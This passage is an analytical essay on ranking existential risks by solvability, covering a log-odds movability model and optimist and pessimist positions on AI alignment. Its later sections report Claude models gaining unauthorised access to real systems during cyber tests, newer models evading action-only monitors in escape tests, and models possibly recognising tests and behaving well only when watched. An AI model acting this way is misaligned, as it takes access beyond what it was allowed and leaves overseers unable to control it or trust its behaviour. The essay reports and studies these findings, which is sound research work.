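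People can repair the damage from a disaster only if some of them survive it. Deutsch compares the response to disasters with medicine, which would achieve little if it taught people to avoid punches but never treated a broken nose. The comparison suits global warming, which people can observe and respond to over decades. It is much less convincing for an engineered disease that spreads around the world in weeks. People need to know how to respond to sudden dangers before they occur, and creating that knowledge in time is a form of prevention.

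New knowledge can also create dangers. Pinker quotes a longer version of Deutsch's motto, in which solutions create new problems that people must solve in turn. Advanced technology is the source of nearly all the risks that Bostrom considers most likely.

Deutsch told Horgan that he worries most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. In the dialogue with Pinker, he called the fear of an AI catastrophe a passing fad. Both views depend on specific claims and don't follow from his general thesis that problems are soluble. For example, he argues that an AI could not rapidly improve its own hardware because it would have to run experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. Critics can dispute that claim without rejecting the general thesis.

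### A model of hidden difficulty

A risk can therefore rank low because people expect it to be solved anyway or because they think nothing can be done. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, combines the two cases in a model, which it introduces with the example of a campaigner who wants a city council to pass a bill. In one version, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has probably taken a firm position that most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. The bill has a 50% chance of passing in both versions, but lobbying seems more likely to change the result if the members are undecided.

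Let p be the chance of a good outcome, such as avoiding a catastrophe. The odds of that outcome are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of this figure. The model assumes that every unit of effort, E, adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = B + αE,

where B stands for the log-odds if nobody makes any extra effort. To find how much another unit of effort changes p, differentiate both sides with respect to E:

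[1 ÷ p(1 − p)] × dp/dE = α.

Rearranging gives

dp/dE = α × p(1 − p).

Forethought calls this quantity movability. It is largest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain either way. For example, adding one to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 98% chance only to 99.3%.

The formula also shows how a belief about p fits into the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is proportional to 1 − p, the chance of a bad outcome, because that is the part of the problem that remains. Tractability, measured as a share of that remaining part, is proportional to p if α and total effort stay the same. A rise in p therefore makes the problem both less important and more tractable.

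| Chance of a good outcome (p) | Relative importance (1 − p) | Relative tractability (p) | Movability if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Optimism can raise or lower a risk's rank, depending on how likely someone initially thought the catastrophe was. If they lower their estimate from 95% to 50%, work on preventing it becomes about five times as valuable. If they then lower it to 5%, the value of that work falls back to its original level.

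Most published estimates of existential risk are far below 50%. On Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war, the movabilities are 0.09, 0.029 and 0.001, assuming the same α for each, which is nearly proportional to the risks. For anyone who accepts estimates this low, greater confidence that a risk will be solved by default lowers its rank almost as much as it lowers the probability. More optimism raises the rank only for people who think the catastrophe is more likely than not.

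### When nobody knows the default chance

In the second version, the true chance is close to either 0% or 100%, and the campaigner doesn't know which. Forethought imagines running many copies of today's civilisation with tiny differences at the start, and defines the true chance as the share of copies in which the outcome is good. Someone's uncertainty about the risk is then uncertainty about this share.

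With α set to 1, the expected movability is the average of p(1 − p) over every value that p might have. If m is the average of p, then

E[p(1 − p)] = E[p] − E[p²] = m − (m² + variance) = m(1 − m) − variance.

The variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.98. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.48², or about 0.23, so the expected movability is 0.25 − 0.23, or 0.02. That is about a thirteenth of what it would be if they knew p was 0.5, even though they would report a 50% chance of a good outcome in both cases.

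The next table compares several beliefs that have the same average of 50%.

| Belief about p | Variance | Expected movability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Any value from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Either 10% or 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Either 2% or 98% | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Either 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent near-total ignorance about a probability, gives extra weight to values close to 0% and 100%, but it still only halves the expected movability. Uncertainty reduces the value of work by a factor of ten or more only if someone is nearly sure the outcome is already settled.

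A small chance that the outcome is still open can also account for most of the value. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that p is 0.02 but gives a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The expected movability is 0.043, more than twice what it would be if p were certain to be 0.02. Nearly three fifths of that comes from the chance that p is 0.5, so the pessimist would do best to choose projects that work well in that case.

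Forethought developed the model to compare two goals, survival and "flourishing", which means reaching a mostly great future if humanity survives. The essay's best guess is that the true chance of flourishing is probably close to zero, with about a 10% chance that it lies between 10% and 95%. Accounting for this uncertainty reduces the expected movability of flourishing by about 60%.

The reduction for survival is smaller, because there is more evidence about it. Nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed, but it is easy to imagine how humanity might survive, for instance if technology stopped advancing much beyond its present level. The adjustment therefore roughly doubles how good survival looks relative to flourishing.

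The essay calls a twofold change small given how uncertain people are, and it is small beside the hundredfold gap between Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war. But if beliefs about AI were much more polarised, the effect could be large enough to rank AI below engineered pandemics. Suppose the average risk is 10% for AI and 3% for pandemics, and people know the pandemic figure accurately. AI would fall behind if uncertainty reduced its movability by more than about two thirds.

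### Differences in influence

The model's main weakness is α, the effect of a unit of effort on the log-odds of a good outcome. Forethought acknowledges that α varies enormously between problems, but ranking by p(1 − p) alone treats it as constant. If α is 13 times as large for a problem with a 2% chance of a good outcome as for one with a 50% chance, work on the two is about equally valuable.

A problem can be solvable even if humanity's default chance of surviving it is low. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 30 years, humanity's chance of survival might be 1% if nobody acted, but 90% with a deflection programme. The programme would add nearly seven to the log-odds of survival, whereas raising a 50% chance to 60% adds only 0.4. The asteroid should go to the top of the list because acting on it would improve humanity's chance so much.

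The letter p stands for different beliefs in the two models of tractability. In Cotton-Barratt's model, it is the chance that effort will produce a solution before total effort reaches some limit, so a higher p always makes work more valuable. In Forethought's, it is the chance of a good outcome before anyone adds effort, so a higher p can make work less valuable. An estimate such as "a 90% chance that we'll solve it" could refer to either belief, and the two readings would have opposite effects on the risk's rank.

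Influence may also vary within a problem, but the formula with the variance holds only if α is independent of p. Suppose again that p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.98, but that effort has ten times as much influence in the bad case because people there have neglected some easy precaution. The expected movability is then 0.11, more than five times the figure with equal influence. Early effort may also be worth more than later effort, since the first researchers on a problem can try ideas that later ones can no longer discover.

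For these reasons, Forethought considers the model less widely applicable than the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. The model is most useful when someone can define a unit of effort and has reason to think it would shift the log-odds by about the same amount whatever the true chance is. For other cases, the essay's rule of thumb is to favour problems of known difficulty over those that may already be settled, all else equal.

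### Acting optimistically about the other factors

Success often depends on several things going well. For example, the chance of a great future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the chance that it flourishes if it survives. Raising one of these chances by a percentage point is therefore worth more when the other is high. Forethought concludes that people working on one factor should act as if they were optimistic about the rest.

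This can change which project is best. Suppose a surviving humanity is equally likely to have an 80% or a 5% chance of flourishing. Project A would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, but only in the 80% case. Project B would raise it by three points, but only in the 5% case.

| Project | Average gain in the chance of survival | Average gain in the chance of surviving and flourishing |
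|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| B | 1.5 points | 0.075 points |

Project B does three times as much for survival, but Project A is more than five times as valuable because it helps in the world where survival leads to something good.

Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on government spending with Thornley, makes a similar point about futures whose value depends on many fragile factors that multiply together. If there are ten factors and humanity achieves only a tenth of what is possible on each, the future has one ten-billionth of its maximum value. Perfecting one factor would make it ten times as good, but that is still only one billionth of the maximum. Shulman therefore sees much more value in preventing a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, in worlds where most other things would go right.

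The rule applies to lists of existential risks because humanity has to survive all of them. A donor choosing between projects to prevent engineered pandemics should give most weight to futures in which AI does not destroy humanity anyway.

The same donor should not lower their estimate of the AI risk on these grounds, because the rule affects the choice between actions and gives no evidence about the risks. If they did lower it, they would also rank work on AI lower.

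### Beliefs that would make safety work unimportant

A numerical estimate makes it easier to see which belief someone is rejecting. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), an essay by a first-year university student choosing a career, estimates how much good one more AI safety researcher would do. It multiplies the chance of an AI catastrophe by the share of that risk the researcher would remove and by the number of people at stake. The only earlier attempt the student found was a 2022 table by Jordan Taylor, which gives higher values because it counts many more future people.

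The essay lists beliefs that would undermine the case for such a career. They correspond closely to the different kinds of optimism and pessimism.

| Belief | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The chance of an AI catastrophe is below 0.38% | Whether the risk will be avoided by default |
| Each doubling of research removes less than 3% of the risk | Whether effort helps |
| Someone equally good would do nearly all of the same work | Whether this person's contribution helps |
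| Other dangers carry an extinction risk of more than 2% per generation | Whether the other factors will go well |
| Humanity would usually recover from an AI catastrophe | How severe the outcome is |

Because the factors multiply, a single extreme belief is enough to justify scepticism, although the essay claims that a sceptic would have to hold many of these beliefs at once. If safety research has no effect on the risk, the size of the risk and the number of future people do not matter. The essay concedes that nobody has measured this effect. It assumes that each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, the low end of a range that an online commenter suggested. The student later found that one of the cited risk estimates was wrong and now recommends the calculation only as an illustration, so its structure is more useful than its dollar figures.

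Counting by doublings avoids the common mistake of dividing a field's total effect by the number of people in it to estimate what one more person would add. Suppose each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, and a field has grown from one researcher to 1,000, or about ten doublings. These doublings have removed about 40% of the original risk, or 0.04% per person, but the next researcher would remove only about 0.0044%. The average overstates the value of joining the field about ninefold. The next person's estimated effect can still be large if enough lives are at stake, but a donor who compares an average for one risk with a marginal figure for another could easily rank them wrongly.

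Effort can also make a risk worse. One commenter on the essay thinks that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggests accounting for this by weighting each outcome by its probability. If each doubling has a 90% chance of reducing the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of increasing it by 10%, the expected reduction is 8%, and at even odds it is zero. Believing that a problem responds to effort is therefore a reason to work on it only if the work is more likely to help than to harm.

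### High risk and Pascal's mugging

Some people compare work on AI safety to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a self-proclaimed wizard asks for someone's wallet in return for a huge but very unlikely reward. The usual reply is that an AI catastrophe is not a tiny possibility, but the comparison also depends on the chance of averting the catastrophe, which is separate from the size of the risk.

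*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) argues that this reply refers to the wrong probability. In its example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands on heads or to hell if it lands on tails. A stranger in an alley promises to make the coin land on heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is tiny. The high risk is no reason to hand over the wallet, because doing so will almost certainly change nothing.

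The argument is sound and applies to any ranking by likelihood, because such a ranking doesn't show whether a particular person's action would change the outcome. According to the essay, individuals do have a reasonable chance of doing so with AI, because almost anyone is only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak support, since being able to reach powerful people does not mean being able to persuade them, and the essay gives no estimate of how often such attempts succeed.

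Two of the essay's readers make a better case. One points out that people often use the high-risk argument to defend action by governments or by society as a whole. The United States government could much more plausibly avert an AI catastrophe than one citizen could. For action on that scale, a high risk is almost enough to show that the problem deserves attention, provided it can be solved with effort.

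Another reader argues that many small contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people could together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each would have, on average, a one in a million chance of making the difference. Together they would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 each, counting only people alive today. If all of them refused because their own chance seemed too small to matter, they would give up the whole percentage point.

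Adding up contributions helps only if the total is substantial. If 10,000 people could lower the risk by no more than a billionth of a percentage point, their combined effort would save less than one life in expectation. The reply therefore depends on the belief that effort can solve the problem, and a high risk alone will not persuade someone who doubts this.

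## Opposite beliefs about solvability in the case of AI

Beliefs about solvability diverge most over alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers expect the ordinary work of AI companies to solve it, while others think nobody will solve it in time. Both groups include people who have spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, but the groups disagree about what to work on next.

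### Shah and Christiano on solutions by default

In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who expected AI safety to turn out well without special effort. Rohin Shah, one of the four, summarised the interviews in a special edition of the Alignment Newsletter. He estimated about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even if longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) did nothing more to prevent one.

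Shah's default still includes a lot of safety work. He expected warning signs to appear before any disaster, and AI researchers in general to respond to them, because nobody wants to build a system with harmful goals. He thought his main disagreement with the pessimists was probably about whether those researchers would solve the problems or apply patches that fail on more capable systems.

His optimism also depends on AI improving gradually. He guessed that the chance of doom would be 70% if progress came in a sudden jump, though he was much less sure of this figure. Since he put the total risk at 10%, he must have given a jump a chance of about 14% at most, because 70% of 14% is about 10%. Someone who accepted his 70% figure but gave a jump a 50% chance would put the total risk at 35% or more.

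Paul Christiano, another of the four, estimated that AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He saw several ways to avoid disaster: the problem might not exist, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. He also thought a concerted effort by longtermists could cut the loss to 5%, because so few people were working on the problem. If an existential catastrophe destroys nearly all of the future's value, that 5-point gain is larger than the gain from eliminating the entire 3% risk that Ord assigns to engineered pandemics. Although Christiano was optimistic about avoiding disaster, his belief that more work could reduce the risk kept AI high on his list.

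One of Christiano's arguments for starting from optimism is weak. He reasoned that few things can each reduce the future's value by a tenth, because otherwise none would be left. A reader of Shah's newsletter replied that even if ten threats in a row each destroyed 90% of the remaining value, the expected value would still be above zero.

The economist Robin Hanson, also among the four, drew a different conclusion about spending. He expected powerful AI to take centuries and thought that roughly a hundred people should pay attention to the problem. He believed the rest of the effort could wait until the danger was clear or researchers had a concrete design to work with. By Hanson's reasoning, safety work is more valuable now that researchers can test it on capable systems.

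Shah and Christiano kept working on alignment. Shah joined Google DeepMind, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center before moving to the US government's AI Safety Institute.

### Belrose and Pope on control

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering", as quoted in Steven Byrnes's critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

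They compare AI with people. Parents, teachers and employers can influence a person only from outside, by talking to them and rewarding or punishing them. AI developers can inspect every number inside a model, adjust all of them during training, and test copies of it as often as they like. They argue that if people manage to bring up mostly decent children with such weak tools, developers should do much better with AI.

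At 1%, AI would rank below engineered pandemics on Ord's figures, and eliminating the risk would achieve less than Christiano hoped to gain by halving the larger risk he estimated. If developers can easily control their systems, pausing AI development is also harder to justify, and preventing misuse becomes relatively more important.

Belrose and Pope set up the website AI Optimists to promote this view. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, a profile of Pope, reports that he won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. His essay disputed the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas and its behaviour stops reflecting human values.

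People can have access to a model's numbers without understanding them. Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accepts that this access is a reason for hope, but argues that slow progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, undermines that hope. The two sides may also have different systems in mind. In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a commenter who worries about AI far smarter than any human is "very optimistic" about staying safe with systems not much smarter than people. If that is the real disagreement, the size of the risk depends on how long AI stays near the human level and whether people can use that time to prepare for much smarter systems.

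### Karnofsky on outcomes that are still open

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took an intermediate position in early 2023. He thought danger from AI was likely by default but far from certain. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety grew no further and made no surprising discoveries. He concluded that extra work was especially valuable because the outcome could go many ways. This matches the p(1 − p) result that effort moves a probability most when it is near 50%.

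Karnofsky divided the problem into two stages. First, developers have to make AI of roughly human ability safe. He thought this might be easy if they rewarded the right behaviour in training and models generalised from it as intended. Second, people have to stop anyone from deploying more dangerous systems, but by then they would have many safe AIs to help with research and monitoring.

This view favours many imperfect measures over a single breakthrough. Developers could train AIs to look for dangers in other AIs, or try hard to provoke bad behaviour before release. Karnofsky expected all such measures to have gaps, but imperfect measures can still prevent harm. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to care about buying time and finding brilliant researchers. Karnofsky's view also gives weight to safety standards, computer security and good relations with regulators.

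He later joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. That conclusion covers the models deployed in summer 2025, so it is compatible with his view that more powerful systems are dangerous by default.

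### Yudkowsky's "death with dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published his "death with dignity" essay on 1 April 2022. The title was an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the argument in three claims. Humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. People should do whatever most increases the log-odds of survival. To do that, they should think of their work as helping humanity die with more dignity.

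Log-odds make progress visible when the chance of success is tiny. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, so both steps count as the same amount of dignity. But in a world of 8 billion people, the first step saves 8 million lives in expectation and the second saves about 1.3 billion. Log-odds can help someone already committed to a desperate problem see that their work matters, but they are a poor guide for a donor choosing between AI and other risks.

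*MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains the psychological reason for talking about dignity. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, when they could do whatever has the best chance, and a more modest goal may keep them working. *Don't die with dignity* accepts Yudkowsky's forecast for the sake of argument but calls his framing depressing. It recommends thinking instead like a losing card player who plays for the few cards that could still win the game.

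At least one reader of Yudkowsky's essay took it as a reason to leave the field. Others objected that "very difficult" does not mean "impossible", and that a low chance of success could still make alignment the best use of someone's time. Their argument is correct for people who care mainly about the number of lives at stake, but less convincing for someone who would give up a career they enjoy to join a huge effort that is likely to fail.

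### MIRI's move from research to advocacy

MIRI had worked mainly on the technical problem of alignment, but its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gave policy and public communication a higher priority than research. One reader welcomed the change, arguing that if researchers cannot solve alignment fast enough, people have to slow down the development of more capable AI.

MIRI's pessimism about research led it to change the problem it was trying to solve, but not to move AI down its list. Someone may rate "solving alignment" as almost intractable and "stopping companies from building superintelligence" as much more tractable. Christiano had made a related point in 2019, that even a proof that alignment is impossible would help, because it would make people more likely to agree not to build dangerous AI.

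MIRI's move to advocacy depends on whether people can be persuaded. Christiano thought the case for AI risk was not yet compelling, so better arguments might still win people over. MIRI considered the case compelling already, which made the lack of response more discouraging. Since MIRI is not optimistic about research, its new strategy requires some optimism about politics.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case to the general public. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* admits that the organisation's next projects would be so different from earlier ones that donors could learn little from its record. Some signs suggest that the public can be reached. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of attention in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction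 and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. This suggests that advocacy is more tractable than it used to be, although it doesn't show how much MIRI contributed.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic chose not to commit to one belief about difficulty. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it planned for three scenarios.

| Scenario | Difficulty of making advanced AI safe | Anthropic's role |
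|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient | Reduce misuse and other near-term harms, and help people benefit from AI sooner |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks and develop safe ways to train AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and warn the world not to build them |

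Anthropic's safety research matters most in the intermediate scenario. Mowshowitz (2026) largely agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic is a great company if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if its methods can't.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strategy in October 2026 as a "race to the top". He argued that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to develop AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. The argument is reasonable in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, building frontier models brings a disaster closer, so the strategy depends on Anthropic noticing in time which scenario it is in and stopping if necessary.

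Critics doubt that it would. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic has abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

In September 2026, he also called for AI companies to give outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, almost the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to AI company staff and too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Outside evaluators could still discover that the pessimistic scenario is true, but on this view they could not make Anthropic act on it.

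### Incidents during safety tests

Some of the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from hacking exercises. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

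Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four other incidents, which Anthropic analyses in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts but not the ones containing the fourth. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

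In a letter to the US Congress, which it later walked back, Anthropic attributed incidents of this kind to the configuration mistake rather than to misaligned goals. That is plausible for models that had been told that nothing was real, but it does not explain the UK tests, where internet access was deliberate.

These incidents are mainly evidence about severity. They raise the estimated chance that a capable model will overstep its instructions with real consequences, though the rate of nine runs in 43 is a poor guide to ordinary use because the exercise called for hacking and the safeguards were off. They are weaker evidence about tractability. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests, which removes the immediate danger but does not change the model's behaviour.

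### METR's reviews

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

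This finding supports a low estimate of the danger from the models Anthropic had in July, but the main reason for that estimate will disappear as models improve. It also suggests that the problem is less tractable, because developers who cannot reliably detect misalignment will find it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a closer study might have found stronger evidence either way.

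Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same weaknesses. Models might have hidden abilities, their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognize tests more often than the company believes. The last is especially troubling because a model that behaves well only when tested would make alignment look easier than it is.

The time left to improve these methods may be short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up its own development, the danger will grow sooner and safety researchers will have less time to respond. Automation could also speed up safety research, but the early signs are mixed. Mowshowitz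 (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

### Weakening oversight

Until alignment is solved, developers can use other AI systems to monitor a model and block harmful actions. These monitors check the model's actions and, often, the reasoning it writes before acting. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that such monitoring is getting harder, partly because newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. When the institute told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

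In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the source of these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. The results mainly affect estimates of tractability, because monitoring is one of the relatively cheap measures that people like Karnofsky hope will work well enough. They also raise the expected severity somewhat, since a model that avoids detection has more time to do damage. But the models in the escape tests were following instructions, so the tests measured their ability to evade a monitor, not their inclination to do so.

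### Current arguments about optimism

Despite this evidence, some people have become more hopeful. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* argues that the first AI systems to transform the economy could be "in many ways, really dumb". Pessimists such as those at MIRI had doubted that systems could be this useful without also having dangerous abilities. Large language models suggest that they can, which would give people powerful help with alignment before they face the most dangerous systems. The essay admits that the case for trusting current models rests mostly on their lack of ability, which is also METR's main reason for calling the risk low.

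One reader objects that most of the risk comes from the superintelligent systems that may follow a few years later. Another expects companies to overcome AI's weakness at long-term planning within two to five years because doing so would be very profitable. A third argues that most alignment research has contributed about as much to AI's capabilities as to its safety, so using AI to do more of it might not help.

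The essay's case for optimism also depends on how developers train their models. Language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, but developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results. The author concedes that the case weakens as reinforcement learning becomes more important. Karnofsky worried about the same trend in 2023, when leading models had received only a little reinforcement learning.

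In reply to one critic, the author says the good news is that controlling AI and automating alignment research now look viable and important, not that alignment will be solved by default. This optimism is about tractability, so it should raise the priority of AI safety work.

### Evidence that would change minds

Christiano said in 2019 that evidence from more powerful systems was the main thing likely to change his mind. In particular, he mentioned a "treacherous turn" that falls short of catastrophe, in which an AI behaves well until it has a chance to act against its overseers. The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence because they show models overstepping limits, but not that the models had been behaving well in order to get the chance.

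Shah said he would worry more if AI progress were sudden, if people still disagreed about the danger once powerful AI existed, or if companies had more to gain from racing one another. He had expected companies to be cautious, since a small lead is not worth a higher risk of extinction. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the opposite. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because each has too much to lose by falling behind. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown are partly reassuring because they suggest that these companies recognise the danger, but that has not been enough to end the race.

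Adam Gleave, the fourth researcher in the 2019 interviews, also said he would worry more if there were an arms race and less if AI researchers began working on safety problems of their own accord.

Karnofsky had not yet seen a convincing argument that luck and imperfect measures will fail. He considered three possible arguments and thought each was less than 50% likely to be right: that AI will quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, that it is very hard to give AI human-level ability without also giving it harmful ambitions, and that a few hostile AIs could defeat a much larger number of safe ones.

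Good behaviour in tests would do little to reassure the pessimists. MIRI expects trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work, and that fear is more plausible when models can tell they are being tested. Progress in interpretability would reassure them more, since *Quick takes* treats the field's slow pace as a reason to lose hope. The same research could also make Belrose and Pope's case much weaker, if developers who could inspect and change every number in a model still failed to remove a dangerous behaviour they knew about.

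## What psychology shows about hope and the judgement of risk

People who have seen much of the same evidence about AI still disagree about whether alignment can be solved, perhaps partly because of how they judge risks. If hope makes a danger look smaller, or disliking the remedy makes the danger look less real, beliefs about solvability will distort the probabilities in a ranking as well as the estimates of tractability. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, but mostly by asking about illness, crime, climate change and charity, and only a few have asked about human extinction.

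### Optimism bias

Neil Weinstein introduced the best-known test of optimism bias in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Students cannot, on average, have better chances than the average student, so Weinstein concluded that they were too optimistic.

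The research comes closest to solvability in its findings about control. The students were especially optimistic about misfortunes they thought people could control, and later studies have found the same link. Someone who knows that exercise helps prevent heart disease may feel safe from it, forgetting that other people can exercise too.

In 2011, the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that this kind of test can produce results that look like optimism where there is none. Suppose 5 of 100 students will get a disease, and each student knows whether they will get it. They compare their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 95 healthy students might answer −1, because a risk of zero is only slightly below 5%, while the other five answer +3. The average answer is −0.8, which looks like optimism bias even though every student is right.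 Weinstein and several colleagues replied in 2013 that the bias also appears with other methods, such as comparing people's predictions with what later happened to them.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether people respond more to good news than to bad. In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 kinds of misfortune, told them how common each one was, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that the method can produce this pattern even if people treat good and bad news alike.

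Some of this research now covers climate change, a danger everyone shares. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change longitudinally predicts low pro-environmental behaviour* (2025) reports that people changed their beliefs more after good news about the climate than after bad news, although the effect appeared only with a large enough sample. People with a stronger bias later did less to protect the environment. They may have felt less urgency or personal responsibility, as people do when they believe others have a problem under control.

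These findings are hard to extend to extinction. Weinstein's test compares people with their peers, but nobody can expect to survive human extinction while everyone else dies. Bostrom also warns that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would not show that people have the same bias about existential ones.

The public does not seem especially hopeful about avoiding extinction either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American participant put the chance of extinction over the next hundred years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15% this century. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The public's estimates depend heavily on the answer format, since people give far lower answers when they state a risk as odds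 instead of a percentage, but these estimates are not evidence of general complacency.

### Solution aversion

People may also doubt that a problem is serious because they dislike the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested whether this explains why American conservatives are more sceptical than liberals about climate science.

In their main experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 55% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Only 22% accepted it when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation. Democrats' belief in the forecast did not depend on the policy.

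The effect is not limited to conservatives. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such crimes happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Disliking a remedy is no evidence about the size of the problem, so these answers must partly reflect what people wanted to be true.

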